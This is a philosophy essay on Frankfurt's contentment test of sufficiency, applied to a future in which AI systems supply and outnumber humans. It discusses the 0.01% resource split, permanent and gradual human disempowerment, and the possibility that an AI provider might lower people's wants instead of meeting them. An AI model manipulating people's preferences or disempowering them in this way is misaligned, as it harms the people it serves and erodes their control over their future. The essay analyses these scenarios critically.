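# Contentment as the Test of Whether Humans Have Enough Beside AI Providers

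## What is the question when humans live on what AI provides?

Sufficientarianism is the view in the ethics of distribution that it matters most that everyone has enough, rather than the same amount. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt famously defended it in 1987. He argued that if everyone had enough money, it would not matter morally that some people had more than others. His proposed test for having enough was whether people are, or could reasonably be, content with what they have.

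Frankfurt had in mind people living among other people, but his test is also relevant to a speculative future in which machines far more capable than humans do nearly all the work, control nearly all the wealth, and leave humans a share to live on. The question is how large that share would have to be. Equality looks unpromising as a standard, because the machines might outnumber humans many times over and each have interests of its own. "Enough" looks more promising, if anyone can say how much is enough, and human contentment is one possible test.

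### Having enough

The sufficiency threshold is the level at which a person counts as having enough. Philosophers usually define sufficientarianism by a positive thesis, that lifting people to this threshold has special importance, and a negative thesis, that differences above it matter little or not at all. Axelsen and Nielsen (2015) point out in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* that the positive thesis is not very controversial, and many people who are not sufficientarians accept it. The disagreement is mostly over the negative thesis. If a sound house is enough, a strict sufficientarian sees no injustice in one family having one and another having twenty.

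Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, describes a softer version, the "shift thesis", on which our reasons for helping people change once they have enough but do not vanish. Timmer also separates two strengths of priority. With absolute priority, the smallest gain to someone below the threshold outranks any gain above it, however large and for however many people. With weighted priority, a big enough gain above the threshold can outweigh a smaller one below it. In practice, the choice matters much more when those above the threshold are minds that could gain enormously than when they are people who can expect only modest gains.

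Every version of the question depends on what is being measured. It might be resources, such as money, land or energy; welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for them; or attitudes, meaning what the person thinks and feels about what they have. These measures can rank the same people differently. For example, two pensioners may have the same income, but one is healthy and the other has an illness that is expensive to treat. Their money is equal, but the healthy one probably has higher welfare. If the healthy one resents the pension and the sick one has accepted it, a measure of attitudes reverses that ranking.

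Frankfurt's view draws on more than one of these measures. He wants people to have enough money, which is a resource, but an attitude, contentment, determines how much is enough. Under Timmer's distinction between the thing distributed and the levels of it that people can have, money is the thing distributed and contentment sets the level that counts as enough. That level can therefore differ from person to person. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) describes the standard as non-comparative, since it doesn't depend on what others have, and as varying with a person's aims and circumstances.

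Under the contentment test, a person has enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with what they have. Being content, in Frankfurt's sense, means having no active interest in getting more, even if one would enjoy more.

The contentment test is attractive for humans living beside much richer beings because they can pass it without being as rich. Its weakness is that adaptive preferences and manipulation can each make a person content without improving their situation. An adaptive preference is one that a person has formed or lowered in response to the limits of their circumstances, as when someone with no prospect of schooling stops wanting it. Manipulation is influence that works by getting around or misusing a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

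### The 0.01% bargain

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) make a concrete proposal for dividing the world in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They consider machines with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to reason, whose interests would matter in their own right. They assume AI of the right design could be conscious, and argue that such minds could have far stronger claims to resources than humans do.

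Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary. They give several reasons why digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, so their case does not depend on any one theory of well-being. Software copies itself quickly, and digital minds could come to outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. They might also need much less energy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds might run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so live thousands of subjective years in a calendar year. Engineers might free them from the boredom and tolerance that reduce human pleasures, or give them wants that take no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

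Ordinary political principles then become awkward to apply. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income because AI has taken their jobs, and digital minds qualify. If the payments are equal, the growing population of digital minds pushes them below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead pays for equal benefit, the money goes to the minds that are cheap to run, because it buys most there. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary from the group Arb Research, offers a partial solution. Many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people consider this unfair discrimination, so a higher payment to humans with higher needs may be permissible too. That seems right about fairness, but it does not help much with the budget if the number of claimants can grow without limit. The commentary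 also identifies a mistake in the longer argument. A large population of digital minds would produce a great deal of well-being in total, but their number is no evidence that they turn resources into well-being more efficiently than humans do.

Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise. They compare three policies:

- 100% of resources to humans
- 100% of resources to super-beneficiaries
- 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans

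A total utilitarian ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, and on that view the 99.99% split is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that, from an ordinary human perspective, the same split may be 90% or more as desirable as humans keeping everything. Their brief explanation is that digital minds would make possible wealth many orders of magnitude beyond today's total. If both estimates hold, each side gives up very little, so people who are unsure which moral theory is right, or who want to avoid a fight, have reason to favour the split in advance. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that keeping to it afterwards is harder, because humans would need some arrangement that protected their share indefinitely against parties who outnumbered and outpaced them.

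Shulman has elsewhere used energy to convey the scale. Humanity now uses roughly ten trillion watts, a little over a thousand watts per person. About 200,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of that would yield around a million watts for each person alive, close to a thousand times what each person uses now. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if computers matched its efficiency, a million watts could power the equivalent of 50,000 brains for each person.

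But a million watts is each person's portion of the whole supply, and the bargain leaves humans only 0.01% of it. That is 100 watts per person, about what a human body runs on and less than a tenth of what people use now. On Earth's sunlight alone, this share would leave people destitute. It would make them wealthy only if the economy spread beyond the planet, so the estimate holds only if "astronomical" is meant literally. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and 0.01% of a 5% capture of that would come to some 200 billion watts per person.

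Even then, the argument has a gap, which the Arb Research commentary identifies. Shulman and Bostrom do not explain why producing a vast amount per human should make 0.01% of an economy 90% as good for humans as all of it. Presumably they have diminishing marginal utility in mind, meaning that each further unit of resources does a person less good than the last, and beyond some high standard of living more resources hardly help.

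Economists often assume that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to a person's well-being. On that assumption, if humans kept all the energy in the solar example, they would be about twelve tenfold steps above where they are today. Cutting their share to a ten-thousandth removes four steps and leaves eight, or two thirds of the gain. In a larger economy, the same cut leaves a larger fraction of the gain. Across ten trillion stars like the Sun, humans would keep 21 steps out of 25, or 84%. Keeping 90% would require an economy large enough for a gain of forty steps before the cut. So the estimate requires either an even larger economy or human wants that level off more sharply than economists usually assume, and nobody knows what people would want with resources on that scale.

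Bostrom had expressed doubts about the levelling-off many years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He grants that in today's world extra resources do a person rapidly less good once their basic needs are met, and remarks that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of more modest means. But this may be because there is little worth buying. Advanced technology might offer new ways to turn resources into well-being, above all by expanding a person's mental powers and prolonging their subjective life, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why the value of these must decline steeply past some point. A person who could buy another thousand years of life with another star's worth of energy might keep wanting more. The Arb Research commentary notes that the two papers do not strictly contradict each other, because the claims in both are tentative. They still point in opposite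 directions on the question that matters most to humans, which is whether more resources would keep making a person much better off.

A sufficientarian could accept the bargain anyway. The 90% estimate is about how good the split would be for humans, and under the negative thesis a gain can be good for someone without giving them a claim of justice to it. Humans might be much better off with a whole galaxy than with a ten-thousandth of one and still have no complaint, if the ten-thousandth lifted them over the threshold. The positive thesis would protect them if their share fell short of enough, because their need would then take priority, absolutely or up to a point depending on the version, over even very large gains to digital minds that already had enough. Digital minds could fall short as well. Shulman and Bostrom foresee that unrestricted copying might drive wages down to the cost of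 keeping a machine running. The demand for support would then be effectively insatiable, so they consider limits on reproduction. With such limits in place, whether 0.01% is a fair share depends on where the human threshold lies.

### Comfortable and powerless

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) expects humanity to end up with something like this bargain and counts it as a great loss. He argues that a mature superintelligence would have no practical use for humans, and so no motive to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. Looking after them well would take almost none of its resources, so even a slight concern for human welfare might be enough to secure them a good life. But they would permanently have only a sliver of the reachable universe, which Nesov estimates contains about four billion galaxies. A given amount of matter supports only so much computation,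 so no human could ever grow into a mind on the level of the AIs in charge. A small share would also limit how long people and civilisations could last in the very distant future, as the stars burn out.

Earlier the same year, in *Levels of Doom*, Nesov had complained that people fail to distinguish disempowerment from either extinction or a truly good future. One cause is that many people already "feel both disempowered and OK". Nesov's standard for a good future is that biological humans have the resources and freedom to become something greater if they choose, with no hard ceiling on how much they can come to matter. This standard allows people to receive help. In a later post, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov maintains that people do not automatically lose agency when something else carries out their actions or gains influence over them, as long as they keep their own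 influence too.

Part of what humans would lack under permanent disempowerment is additional wealth, which a sufficientarian can accept. The lack of control is harder to dismiss because control is a positional good, meaning that its value to one holder depends on how much others have. A sound house keeps out the rain whatever the neighbours own, but one vote makes its owner a dictator if nobody else has any and counts for much less if everyone else has two. So a 0.01% share of astronomical wealth could still be a fortune, while the same share of control would give humans almost no say over the future, however large that future grows. Anyone who thinks humans need enough of both will have to divide wealth and control on different terms.

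But humans may not mind being disempowered. A person who feels disempowered but perfectly all right, and has no active interest in changing things, is content in Frankfurt's sense. The contentment test therefore counts them as having enough and leaves out the loss Nesov describes. How people feel can't settle by itself whether the test is right. Someone who shares Nesov's view will distrust the test because it leaves out that loss, while someone who trusts the test will ask what is wrong with a comfortable life that the person living it would not trade.

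Comfort of this kind also depends on the continued goodwill of whoever provides it. One reader answered Nesov with an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. The sunlight Earth needs would be worth as little to machines building a shell of collectors around the Sun as a couple of dollars are to a billionaire, but billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who could use them. Nesov replied that humanity as a whole is a far more conspicuous cause than any one stranger, and that supporting it would take few of the machines' resources. The reply has some force, but it implies that needing few resources is not enough and that the machines must also care.

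Humans could come to depend on such machines without any conquest. The computer scientist David Duvenaud argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even if every AI did exactly as its operators told it. He argued that AI would displace people from the economy and then from politics, and that machines talking to each other would increasingly shape the culture people live in. Duvenaud co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* summarises that paper as describing an economy, state and culture that rely less and less on human participation while humans go on depending on all three.

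An AI provider is an AI system, or a society of them, that supplies the goods humans live on and can also influence those humans. It need not be malicious or even have a plan. A single party has seldom held both powers so completely over so many people. The provider of their food, housing and medicine would also supply much of the conversation, advice, schooling and entertainment from which they form their idea of what to want.

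Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might protect the human share by designing new digital minds that sincerely support it, and then ask whether it is objectionable to engineer a mind's preferences to ensure its consent. They compare this with parents, who routinely teach their children values but would cause more unease if they edited genes to set a child's dispositions. The same question arises when an AI shapes the preferences of the humans it provides for. An AI provider that owed humans enough could give them more until they were content, or make them want less until they were content with what they already had. The humans would pass the contentment test either way, and the second course might well take fewer resources.

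## What does it take to be content with what one has?

Whether humans living on an AI provider's supplies would pass the contentment test depends on what contentment requires. Frankfurt explained this in the seventh section of "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), beginning with two meanings of "enough". A guest who pushes away a plate and says "I've had enough" usually means that more would be unwelcome. A cook who pours water into a pan and says "that should be enough" means that the amount will do, though a little more might do just as well. Frankfurt uses the word as the cook does, so a person with enough money has met a standard, but more money could still make their life better.

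Frankfurt's standard for having enough is well above survival. He remarks that people are not generally content to live on the brink, and he denies that someone with barely enough has enough in his sense. A family that pays its rent every month but would lose its home if the boiler broke is getting by, but still has good reason to want more.

The standard is either that a person is content with what they have or that it would be reasonable for them to be, and Frankfurt says in a note that his argument works with either one. He also says that a contented person does not, or could not reasonably, blame any unhappiness in their life on having too little money.

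A person can be content in this sense and still want more. Suppose a librarian would prefer a higher salary and sometimes gives up a free Saturday for a paid shift. She can still be content, because neither of these amounts to an active interest in getting more. She does not resent her salary or worry about it, and she makes no serious effort to find a job that pays better. Someone who gave up every Saturday would begin to look actively interested, but Frankfurt does not specify how much sacrifice is too much.

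Contentment is also different from pleasure. Davies (2023), in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, gives the example of someone raised vegetarian who knows they might enjoy meat more but is still content with vegetables. Frankfurt applies this to life in general, saying that a person may know that more satisfaction is available and still be "satisfied with the amount of satisfaction he already has". Two people could therefore have equally pleasant lives though only one is content, and measuring their pleasure would not show which.

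### Settling for less than the best

Frankfurt's account conflicts with a common view of rationality. *A New Defense of Satisficing* (Weber 2009) notes that many people hold that a rational person looking after their own interests will maximise their own good. On that view, a contented person who could do better but doesn't try is making a mistake. The main alternative is satisficing, which means choosing what is satisfactory instead of what is best. Byron's *Introduction* traces the concept to the American scholar Herbert Simon.

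Davies separates two kinds of satisficing, both of which might pass for contentment. Two people might each rent the first decent flat they see. One stops looking because a better flat isn't worth the time a longer search would take. This is instrumental satisficing, and it is a way of maximising, since settling for an adequate flat is the best strategy overall. The other stops because the flat is good enough, and would have stopped even if searching took no time or effort. This is pure satisficing, and many people consider it irrational.

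Frankfurt has the pure kind in mind. He points out that a person who declines to seek more because the drawbacks would outweigh the gain is still trying to get as much as possible. He thinks being satisfied with how things are is itself an excellent reason for having no great interest in changing them. His example is a man who has the satisfactory life he wanted and who deeply and happily loves an altogether worthy woman. People do not ordinarily criticise him on the grounds that he could have found someone even better, and their reason need not be that the search would have been too much trouble.

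Mulligan (2015), in *On Harry Frankfurt’s "Equality as a Moral Ideal"*, argues from the example that when people have something good and meaningful that many others lack, they have a moral responsibility to appreciate it. Frankfurt needs only the weaker claim that the man has done nothing wrong. This claim is also easier to apply to humans whom an AI provider supplies equally well, because none of them would have anything the others lacked.

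The example may make Frankfurt's position look stronger than it is, though. People who love someone are attached to that person and would refuse a substitute for reasons that have little to do with having enough. Few people feel that way about a salary. A man who turned down higher pay for an otherwise identical job would seem much odder than the man who stays with the woman he loves.

*We Are Optimizers* describes a seller named Moe who can take either of two offers, with no delay between them. One is 20% higher, and Moe cares only about the price. According to a popular objection to satisficing, taking the lower offer would be irrational, because whatever makes it a good offer makes the higher one better.

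Frankfurt accepts that it would be irrational to prefer less of a good thing to more when the choice is between the two. His contented person would take more if offered it, and might be pleased to get it. But he claims that satisfied people need not look for such choices, and may never compare their situation with the alternatives. The philosopher Michael Slote goes further in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, arguing that people may sometimes rationally reject what is better for themselves in favour of what is good enough. The contentment test does not depend on this more controversial claim. Contented humans might happily accept a larger share from an AI provider if it offered one, so their contentment would show only that they were not pressing for more.

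Instrumental satisficing is a poor basis for a sufficiency threshold. Davies notes that if people have stopped seeking more because the risk or cost is too great, the state or someone else might be able to reduce it. Treating these people as having enough assumes an answer to the question at issue, whether they should be in that position. If humans gave up seeking influence over far more capable machines because any attempt would be hopeless, they might look from the outside just like people who did not care about influence, but they would seek it if doing so became easy.

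### Contentment by default

Frankfurt concedes that contentment can have unattractive causes. A person may have neither resentment nor ambition because they are dull, timid or slavish, or because they lack the energy to want much. He calls this being content by default.

Frankfurt holds that contentment can rest on an intelligent and searching appraisal of one's own life. People who make such an appraisal ask whether their circumstances let them live in a way they find satisfying, given what matters to them, without having to ask whether some other life would be better. If they find that nothing in their situation makes them resentful or restless, and they approve of their readiness to accept it, their contentment is no sign of laziness or a weak imagination. Frankfurt adds in a note that discouragement can lead people to settle for too little.

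Frankfurt leaves out comparisons because he thinks people who measure their lives against other people's lose sight of what they themselves care about, a concern that recurs throughout the essay. In a review of Frankfurt's book *On Inequality* (2015), which reprints the essay with slight revisions, Weithman says Frankfurt would have people consider their individual capacities, particular needs and best potentialities instead. Considering their best potentialities could make the appraisal quite demanding for humans who live on what machines provide. A gifted engineer with every comfort might conclude, without comparing herself to anyone, that most of her abilities were going to waste.

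However, Frankfurt never says that having enough requires this kind of appraisal. He mentions it to show that contented people may be thoughtful, but his definition, the absence of an active interest in more, fits the dull person just as well. If the test is people's actual attitudes, then people who are content by default have enough.

Five years later, Frankfurt defined a related idea, satisfaction, in a similarly negative way when he was trying to explain what makes a desire truly a person's own. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt defined it purely as the absence of any tendency in the person's mind as a whole to change how it is. Peeters considers this too weak, and at odds with Frankfurt's own picture of persons as active in shaping their will. Frankfurt's two essays have different subjects, but the same worry applies to both. A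 person can lack any wish for change whether they have thought hard about their life or never thought about it.

Davies considers people whose cognitive disabilities prevent them from stepping back and judging their lives as a whole. If contentment requires a positive judgement of that sort, they can never be content, however well things go for them. If it requires only not wanting more, they may count as content while quite unhappy, because they cannot form the relevant desire. Davies therefore describes a separate notion, felt contentment, which is the relaxed and gently pleasant feeling of having no immediate worries and being absorbed in an enjoyable moment. It requires no detachment, and too much detachment can interfere with it.

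People can feel content because they do not understand how bad their situation is, so Davies does not treat the feeling as proof that they have what justice requires. But people who often feel content are probably fairly secure and have much of what they need. People can also be satisfied with their lives on reflection but rarely feel content. A parent with three small children, for example, may rarely have a relaxed moment and still want no other life.

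### Contentment with money and contentment with life

Frankfurt describes two circumstances in which a person has enough money. In one, nothing about their life distresses them very much. In the other, they are unhappy in a way that more money would not relieve. They may lack love, a sense that life is meaningful, or satisfaction with their own character, and money can't buy these or anything close to a substitute. A rich man grieving for his wife has enough money in this second sense.

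The second circumstance would matter a great deal to humans living on what AI provides. Imagine a surgeon who has a fine house and excellent medical care but no patients, because machines now operate better than she ever did. She is miserable because nobody needs her. If a larger allowance would not help, she has enough money by Frankfurt's test. So does a former mayor who cannot bear that machines now make every important decision, if no sum of money would change how he feels. Every member of a society could despair at having lost their purpose and power and still have enough by this test.

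Whether the mayor passes the test depends on what money can buy. Frankfurt acknowledges that people sometimes need a certain amount of money before they can obtain or enjoy other goods. If a larger share of the world's resources would give humans real influence over the machines, their distress at being powerless comes partly from having too little, and they fail even this narrow test. The surgeon's problem is harder to fix with money, because even if she paid people to let her operate on them, they still wouldn't need her.

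Frankfurt's essay does not imply that such people have no complaint. It is about how a society should distribute money, and a person with enough money may be owed other things. In a later essay he distinguished having less than others from being treated without respect. Weithman reports Frankfurt's view that people who are treated disrespectfully feel that significant elements of their lives count for nothing. The surgeon and the mayor might well feel this. If so, they would have a grievance that Frankfurt took seriously, but it would have no bearing on whether they had enough money.

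The political philosopher Robert Huseby applies the test to the whole of a person's life, which is one way to include such losses. On Davies's account of Huseby's view, people have enough when they are satisfied with the overall quality of their lives and have good reason to be. By this standard, the surgeon and the mayor do not have enough, and they need useful work or a say in decisions more than a larger allowance.

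But the wider test has a problem, because much of what makes people unhappy is nobody else's responsibility. The grieving man fails it too, perhaps for the rest of his life. If people have a strong claim to more until they are content with life as a whole, his claim never weakens, even though nothing anyone could give him would help. Davies mentions people who are unhappy in love, and a racist who is unhappy because others have political equality. Some people may even find it intolerable not to be rich enough to have great power over others. Davies denies that anyone else has reason to satisfy that preference.

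Davies's solution is to count only the benefits that are properly the state's business. Contentment marks the point beyond which providing more of these matters less, but the state need not make people content. This works fairly well for a state with a limited role, but it is less clear what would lie outside the business of an AI provider that supplied nearly everything and ran most institutions. It could hardly dismiss the surgeon's loss of purpose as a private misfortune if its own arrangements had caused it. Davies's reply applies to the mayor if he misses having power over other people, but wanting some say in what happens to his own town is much more ordinary.

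A test that covers the whole of life also requires much more knowledge of the people it covers. Weithman raises this objection even to Frankfurt's version. Parents can divide things among their children according to what each one needs and cares about, because they know their children well. To do the same, a government would have to gather far more information about its citizens than it could or should. An AI provider that talked to people every day might be able to gather that information, but this would not answer the objection that it shouldn't.

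### When some people cannot have enough

Hun Chung makes two main criticisms of Frankfurt in *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?*, both about what to do when there isn't enough for everyone. Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, with only forty units available. If the units are divided equally, everyone gets four and dies. Frankfurt suggests ensuring that as many people as possible have enough, which seems to mean giving five units each to eight of them.

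Chung replies that five units is only enough to survive, and Frankfurt himself insisted that bare survival is not enough. Chung therefore gives each person a second, higher threshold for contentment. Three of the ten need six units to be content, two need seven, and the others need eight, nine, ten, eleven and twelve. To make as many people as possible content, we would give the six who are easiest to satisfy exactly what they need, which uses up all forty units. The other four would die, although giving eight people five units each would have saved two more. That alternative would leave nobody content, so by Frankfurt's standard it would be the worst possible result.

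Frankfurt was more careful than this suggests. In a passage that Chung quotes, Frankfurt calls his policy especially compelling when having enough coincides with avoiding catastrophic harm. The two don't coincide in Chung's example. Still, Frankfurt gives no rule for cases where they differ, and they usually do.

Chung considers two repairs. The first, from Huseby, adds a lower threshold at survival and gives strong priority to anyone below it, which would save all eight. But Huseby also gives people who fall short of contentment absolute priority over people who have reached it, and Chung objects that this can waste resources. Suppose one person is already content, another has nothing and needs five units to live, and only one unit is left. Huseby's rule gives the unit to the second person, who dies anyway. This seems a minor fault, and giving priority only to help that does some good would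 avoid it. The second repair forbids any distribution that breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject, such as one against letting more people die than necessary. Chung points out that egalitarians could add the same restriction to their view, so examples of scarcity would no longer favour Frankfurt's.

The second criticism uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family has one healthy, happy child and another with a painful disability. In the city, the disabled child would get better care and be less miserable, though still not happy, while the healthy child would come to dislike life there. In the suburbs, the healthy child would thrive, gaining more than the disabled child would gain in the city. Nagel favours the city because the disabled child's needs are more urgent. Frankfurt agrees that they are more urgent, but because the child does not have enough, not because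 the child has less than the other. Chung points out that one child would be content in the suburbs and neither would be in the city, so a family that wanted as many contented members as possible would choose the suburbs.

Chung argues that Frankfurt could not favour the city even if the healthy child would be content in both places, because the disabled child would move closer to contentment without reaching it. This weaker step relies on Frankfurt's remark that one more unit is no use to a starving person who needs five. Frankfurt concluded from this only that people below a threshold do not necessarily benefit from getting closer to it. Some still could, and the disabled child clearly would. Chung's argument is stronger for Nagel's original example, where a sufficientarian could recommend the city only by giving extra weight to helping the worse off even when the help does not lift them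 over any threshold. That is the central idea of prioritarianism, a rival view that tends to favour more equal distributions.

Most of this does not count against the contentment standard. Both criticisms are aimed at the rule of making as many people as possible content, and someone could reject that rule while still accepting that people have enough when they are content. Davies helps to explain why the rule goes wrong. A sufficiency threshold can mark the point where people's claims weaken or end, or the point below which their claims are urgent, and Davies doubts that one threshold can do both. Contentment suits the first purpose, but if it also served the second, everyone who was less than content would be an urgent case. Davies suggests that the lower threshold, for urgent claims, should be whether people find their lives tolerable.

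Chung's first example raises a difficulty for the standard itself, because the example depends on people needing different amounts to be content. Frankfurt regards this variation as a strength of his view, since it respects what each person cares about. But in Chung's example, six people survive because they are easy to please. If there were also four hundred digital minds, each content with a tenth of a unit, the same rule would give all forty units to the digital minds and leave the humans with nothing. When there is plenty for everyone, being easy to please becomes a disadvantage, because the most demanding of Chung's ten people would have a claim to twelve units and the least demanding to only six.

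## Does actual contentment count, or only reasonable contentment?

Under Frankfurt's definition, people have enough if they are content with what they have or if they could reasonably be content with it. He is right, in his note, that the choice between these standards makes no difference in his own discussion, because he was arguing against equality as an ideal and neither standard refers to what other people have. But a government or an AI provider deciding how much to give people would have to choose, because the two standards often give different results.

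Suppose four people differ in whether they are content with their money and in whether they have good reason to be:

- A retired teacher owns her flat, has a secure pension and spends most days with friends or in her garden. She is content, and nothing about her finances should worry her.
- A widower is just as content with his pension. He doesn't know that the fund behind it is insolvent and that his payments will stop next year.
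- A cleaner works two jobs, can't afford a dentist and resents it.
- A rich man has been miserable for years because he can't buy the yacht he wanted, an example from Hiebert (2015), in *Is Sufficientarianism Sufficient?*

The verdict on each person depends on which kind of contentment counts:

| | Only actual contentment counts | Only reasonable contentment counts | Either will do | Both are necessary |
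|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Widower | Enough | Not enough | Enough | Not enough |
| Cleaner | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Rich man | Not enough | Enough | Enough | Not enough |

If only actual contentment counts, the widower has no claim to help and the rich man may have a claim to a yacht, and both results seem wrong. Reasonable contentment reverses them. If either kind is enough, as the word "or" literally suggests, only the cleaner falls short. Frankfurt probably did not mean this, since his note treats the two standards as rival views, but this rule requires the least from whoever has to provide. Requiring both kinds demands the most, since the rich man would keep his claim for as long as he stayed discontented.

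Weithman reads Frankfurt as wanting people to have enough for lives they could reasonably regard as satisfying, and *Is Harry Frankfurt’s ‘Doctrine of Sufficiency’ Sufficient?* also describes Frankfurt's standard as reasonable contentment. This is the more plausible view of what people are due, but it needs an account of what makes contentment reasonable. The widower's case shows one difficulty. Suppose the pension fund has written to him every year to say that his money is safe. His evidence gives him good reason to be content, but the facts don't. The table uses the facts, and a test of what people can claim probably has to, because otherwise a good enough liar could make anyone's contentment reasonable.

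### A level at which most people would be content

Huseby applies the test to the whole of a person's life and sets two thresholds. The lower one was the means of subsistence when he first set out the view in 2010, and Davies reports that it had become basic needs by 2020. The upper one is contentment, which he defines differently from Frankfurt, as "satisfaction with the overall quality of one's life" (quoted by Hiebert). On this definition, a person can be content and still want to improve their lot.

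This change helps with two kinds of people who are a problem for Frankfurt's account. Hiebert points out that many millionaires still have an active interest in getting more. She also cites the philosopher Paula Casal, who observed that someone far below the poverty line may be dissatisfied and yet have no active interest in more, because improvement seems too unlikely to bother trying. If contentment is just the absence of an active interest in more, the poor person has it and the millionaire lacks it. Huseby's definition does better, because a millionaire who enjoys making deals can be satisfied with life, and a poor person who has given up hope is not.

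Contentment is a high standard for an upper threshold, but a low threshold would make the negative thesis hard to believe. Huseby (2017) remarks in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons* that the thesis becomes more controversial as the threshold gets lower. If having enough meant having food and a bed, the thesis would imply that the gap between a hostel resident and a billionaire is irrelevant to justice. It is easier to accept that the remaining differences don't matter once everyone is satisfied with their life.

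However, some people are very hard to satisfy. Huseby considers someone who needs plover's eggs and an antique clarinet to be content. If having enough means being content, this person has a claim to them, while a neighbour content with hen's eggs and a radio does not. Philosophers call this the problem of expensive tastes. Davies gives more ordinary examples: people who want three or four foreign holidays by plane each year, or who keep the heating at 30°C. These preferences aren't wrong in themselves, but it seems unfair to make other people pay for them. The New Rambler's *Why Equality Matters*, a review of Frankfurt's book, adds that advertising, or a life among extreme wealth, can lead people to refuse to be content with what is truly enough.

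Huseby therefore revised the upper threshold. People have enough if their level of welfare gives them "a reasonable chance of being content", which requires only that most people would be content at that level. The lover of plover's eggs has enough once she reaches that level, even if she remains discontented.

In Huseby's definition, "reasonable" describes a probability, whereas in Frankfurt's it describes an attitude that a person has reason to take. Huseby's definition therefore doesn't require anyone to decide whether it is sensible to care so much about plover's eggs. In principle, researchers could find Huseby's threshold by asking large numbers of people how they feel about their lives.

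The researchers would first have to decide what counts as "most". Suppose that 55 people in a hundred are content on an ordinary wage, 80 on twice that wage and 95 on ten times as much. All three are majorities, so "most" could put the threshold at any of these levels. Hiebert also asks whether a person must be completely satisfied to count as content, or only 70% satisfied. The threshold would also depend on which hundred people the researchers asked. People used to luxury would raise it, and anyone who could lower a whole population's expectations would lower the threshold too.

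### Silk sheets and simple lives

Hiebert argues that the revision goes too far. She imagines a patient with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin break open at the slightest touch. This patient can be content in bed only with the finest, most expensive silk sheets. Most people would be content with cotton, so by Huseby's rule the patient seems to have no claim to silk, though most of us would think otherwise. Huseby could reply that a reasonable chance means a reasonable chance for someone with that illness. Hiebert then asks why the rule shouldn't also consider what would give a reasonable chance to someone with a passion for plover's eggs.

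Hiebert's objection has a good answer, at least in the patient's case. Hiebert compares people by the sheets they have, but Huseby's threshold is a level of welfare. A patient with open sores is much worse off on cotton sheets than a healthy person is, and most people would not be content to be in that much pain. So the patient falls below the threshold and has a claim to silk. The lover of plover's eggs who has to eat hen's eggs is well fed and in no pain, and most people would be content to be that well off.

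This answer works only if welfare is more than satisfaction. If a person's welfare is just how satisfied they are with their life, someone made miserable by hen's eggs may be as badly off as the patient. To distinguish the two cases, Huseby has to count pain and ill health as bad for people in a way that disappointment over eggs is not. That judgement about what matters in a life does not come from asking people whether they are content.

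Davies suggests another way to separate such cases. The harder and more burdensome it would be for someone to change a preference, the stronger their claim. Davies is discussing the lower threshold of a tolerable life, but the idea applies equally well to contentment. The patient can't decide to have tougher skin, while most people could get used to hen's eggs. The rule is less helpful with someone who grew up in great luxury and can't adjust, because it gives that person a strong claim. It would also weaken everyone's claims if preferences became easy to change.

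Davies also argues that satisfying one person with expensive tastes often means leaving several others unsatisfied, which is a practical reason to help the others first. Davies adds that people who seem to have everything they need but say that life is intolerable may be exaggerating, or may not have thought about how much worse life could be, so it is fair to ask them for better evidence.

The point about cost depends on scarcity. An AI provider with the resources of a solar system could give everyone plover's eggs using a tiny share of them, and many tastes that are expensive today would become easy to satisfy. Other tastes would take their place, such as a wish for extra centuries of life that require a star's worth of energy.

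Hiebert next considers someone who has chosen to live with very little and is perfectly content. Most people would not be content to live that way, so by the revised rule this person does not have enough. Huseby could say that the rule applies only to people who demand more than most, and that those who are content with less have enough. But Hiebert sees no reason to count the contentment of people who have less while ignoring the discontent of people who have more.

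The minimalist case is a weaker objection than the patient's. Falling below the threshold means having a claim to more, and people can decline what they have a claim to. Someone who has given away most of their furniture may find it odd to hear that they lack enough, but they lose nothing by being free to ask for a sofa. Huseby's 2017 article makes a similar distinction about autonomy. Severely oppressed people with very few options may still be autonomous enough for others to respect what they want, but this doesn't show that they have as much autonomy as justice requires. Similarly, respect for the minimalist's choice is a reason not to force furniture on them, but it doesn't show that nobody had to offer it.

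The rule goes wrong when resources are short. If everyone below the threshold takes priority, the contented minimalist is helped before a miserable person just above it. Still, treating everyone who is content with less as having enough would be risky, because it would give those who provide for others a reason to prefer recipients who want little, and perhaps to produce them.

Hiebert's last doubt is whether most people are content at any level of welfare. If they aren't, no amount counts as enough, and the negative thesis never applies. She appeals to everyday observation, including middle-class North Americans who expect to be satisfied once they have a bigger house or a second car. This counts more against Frankfurt's definition than Huseby's, since people can want a bigger house and still be satisfied with their lives overall. But nobody knows whether the same would hold for people who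 could have almost anything. If new goods kept making them want more, the level at which most were content might keep rising.

### What a caring stranger would settle for

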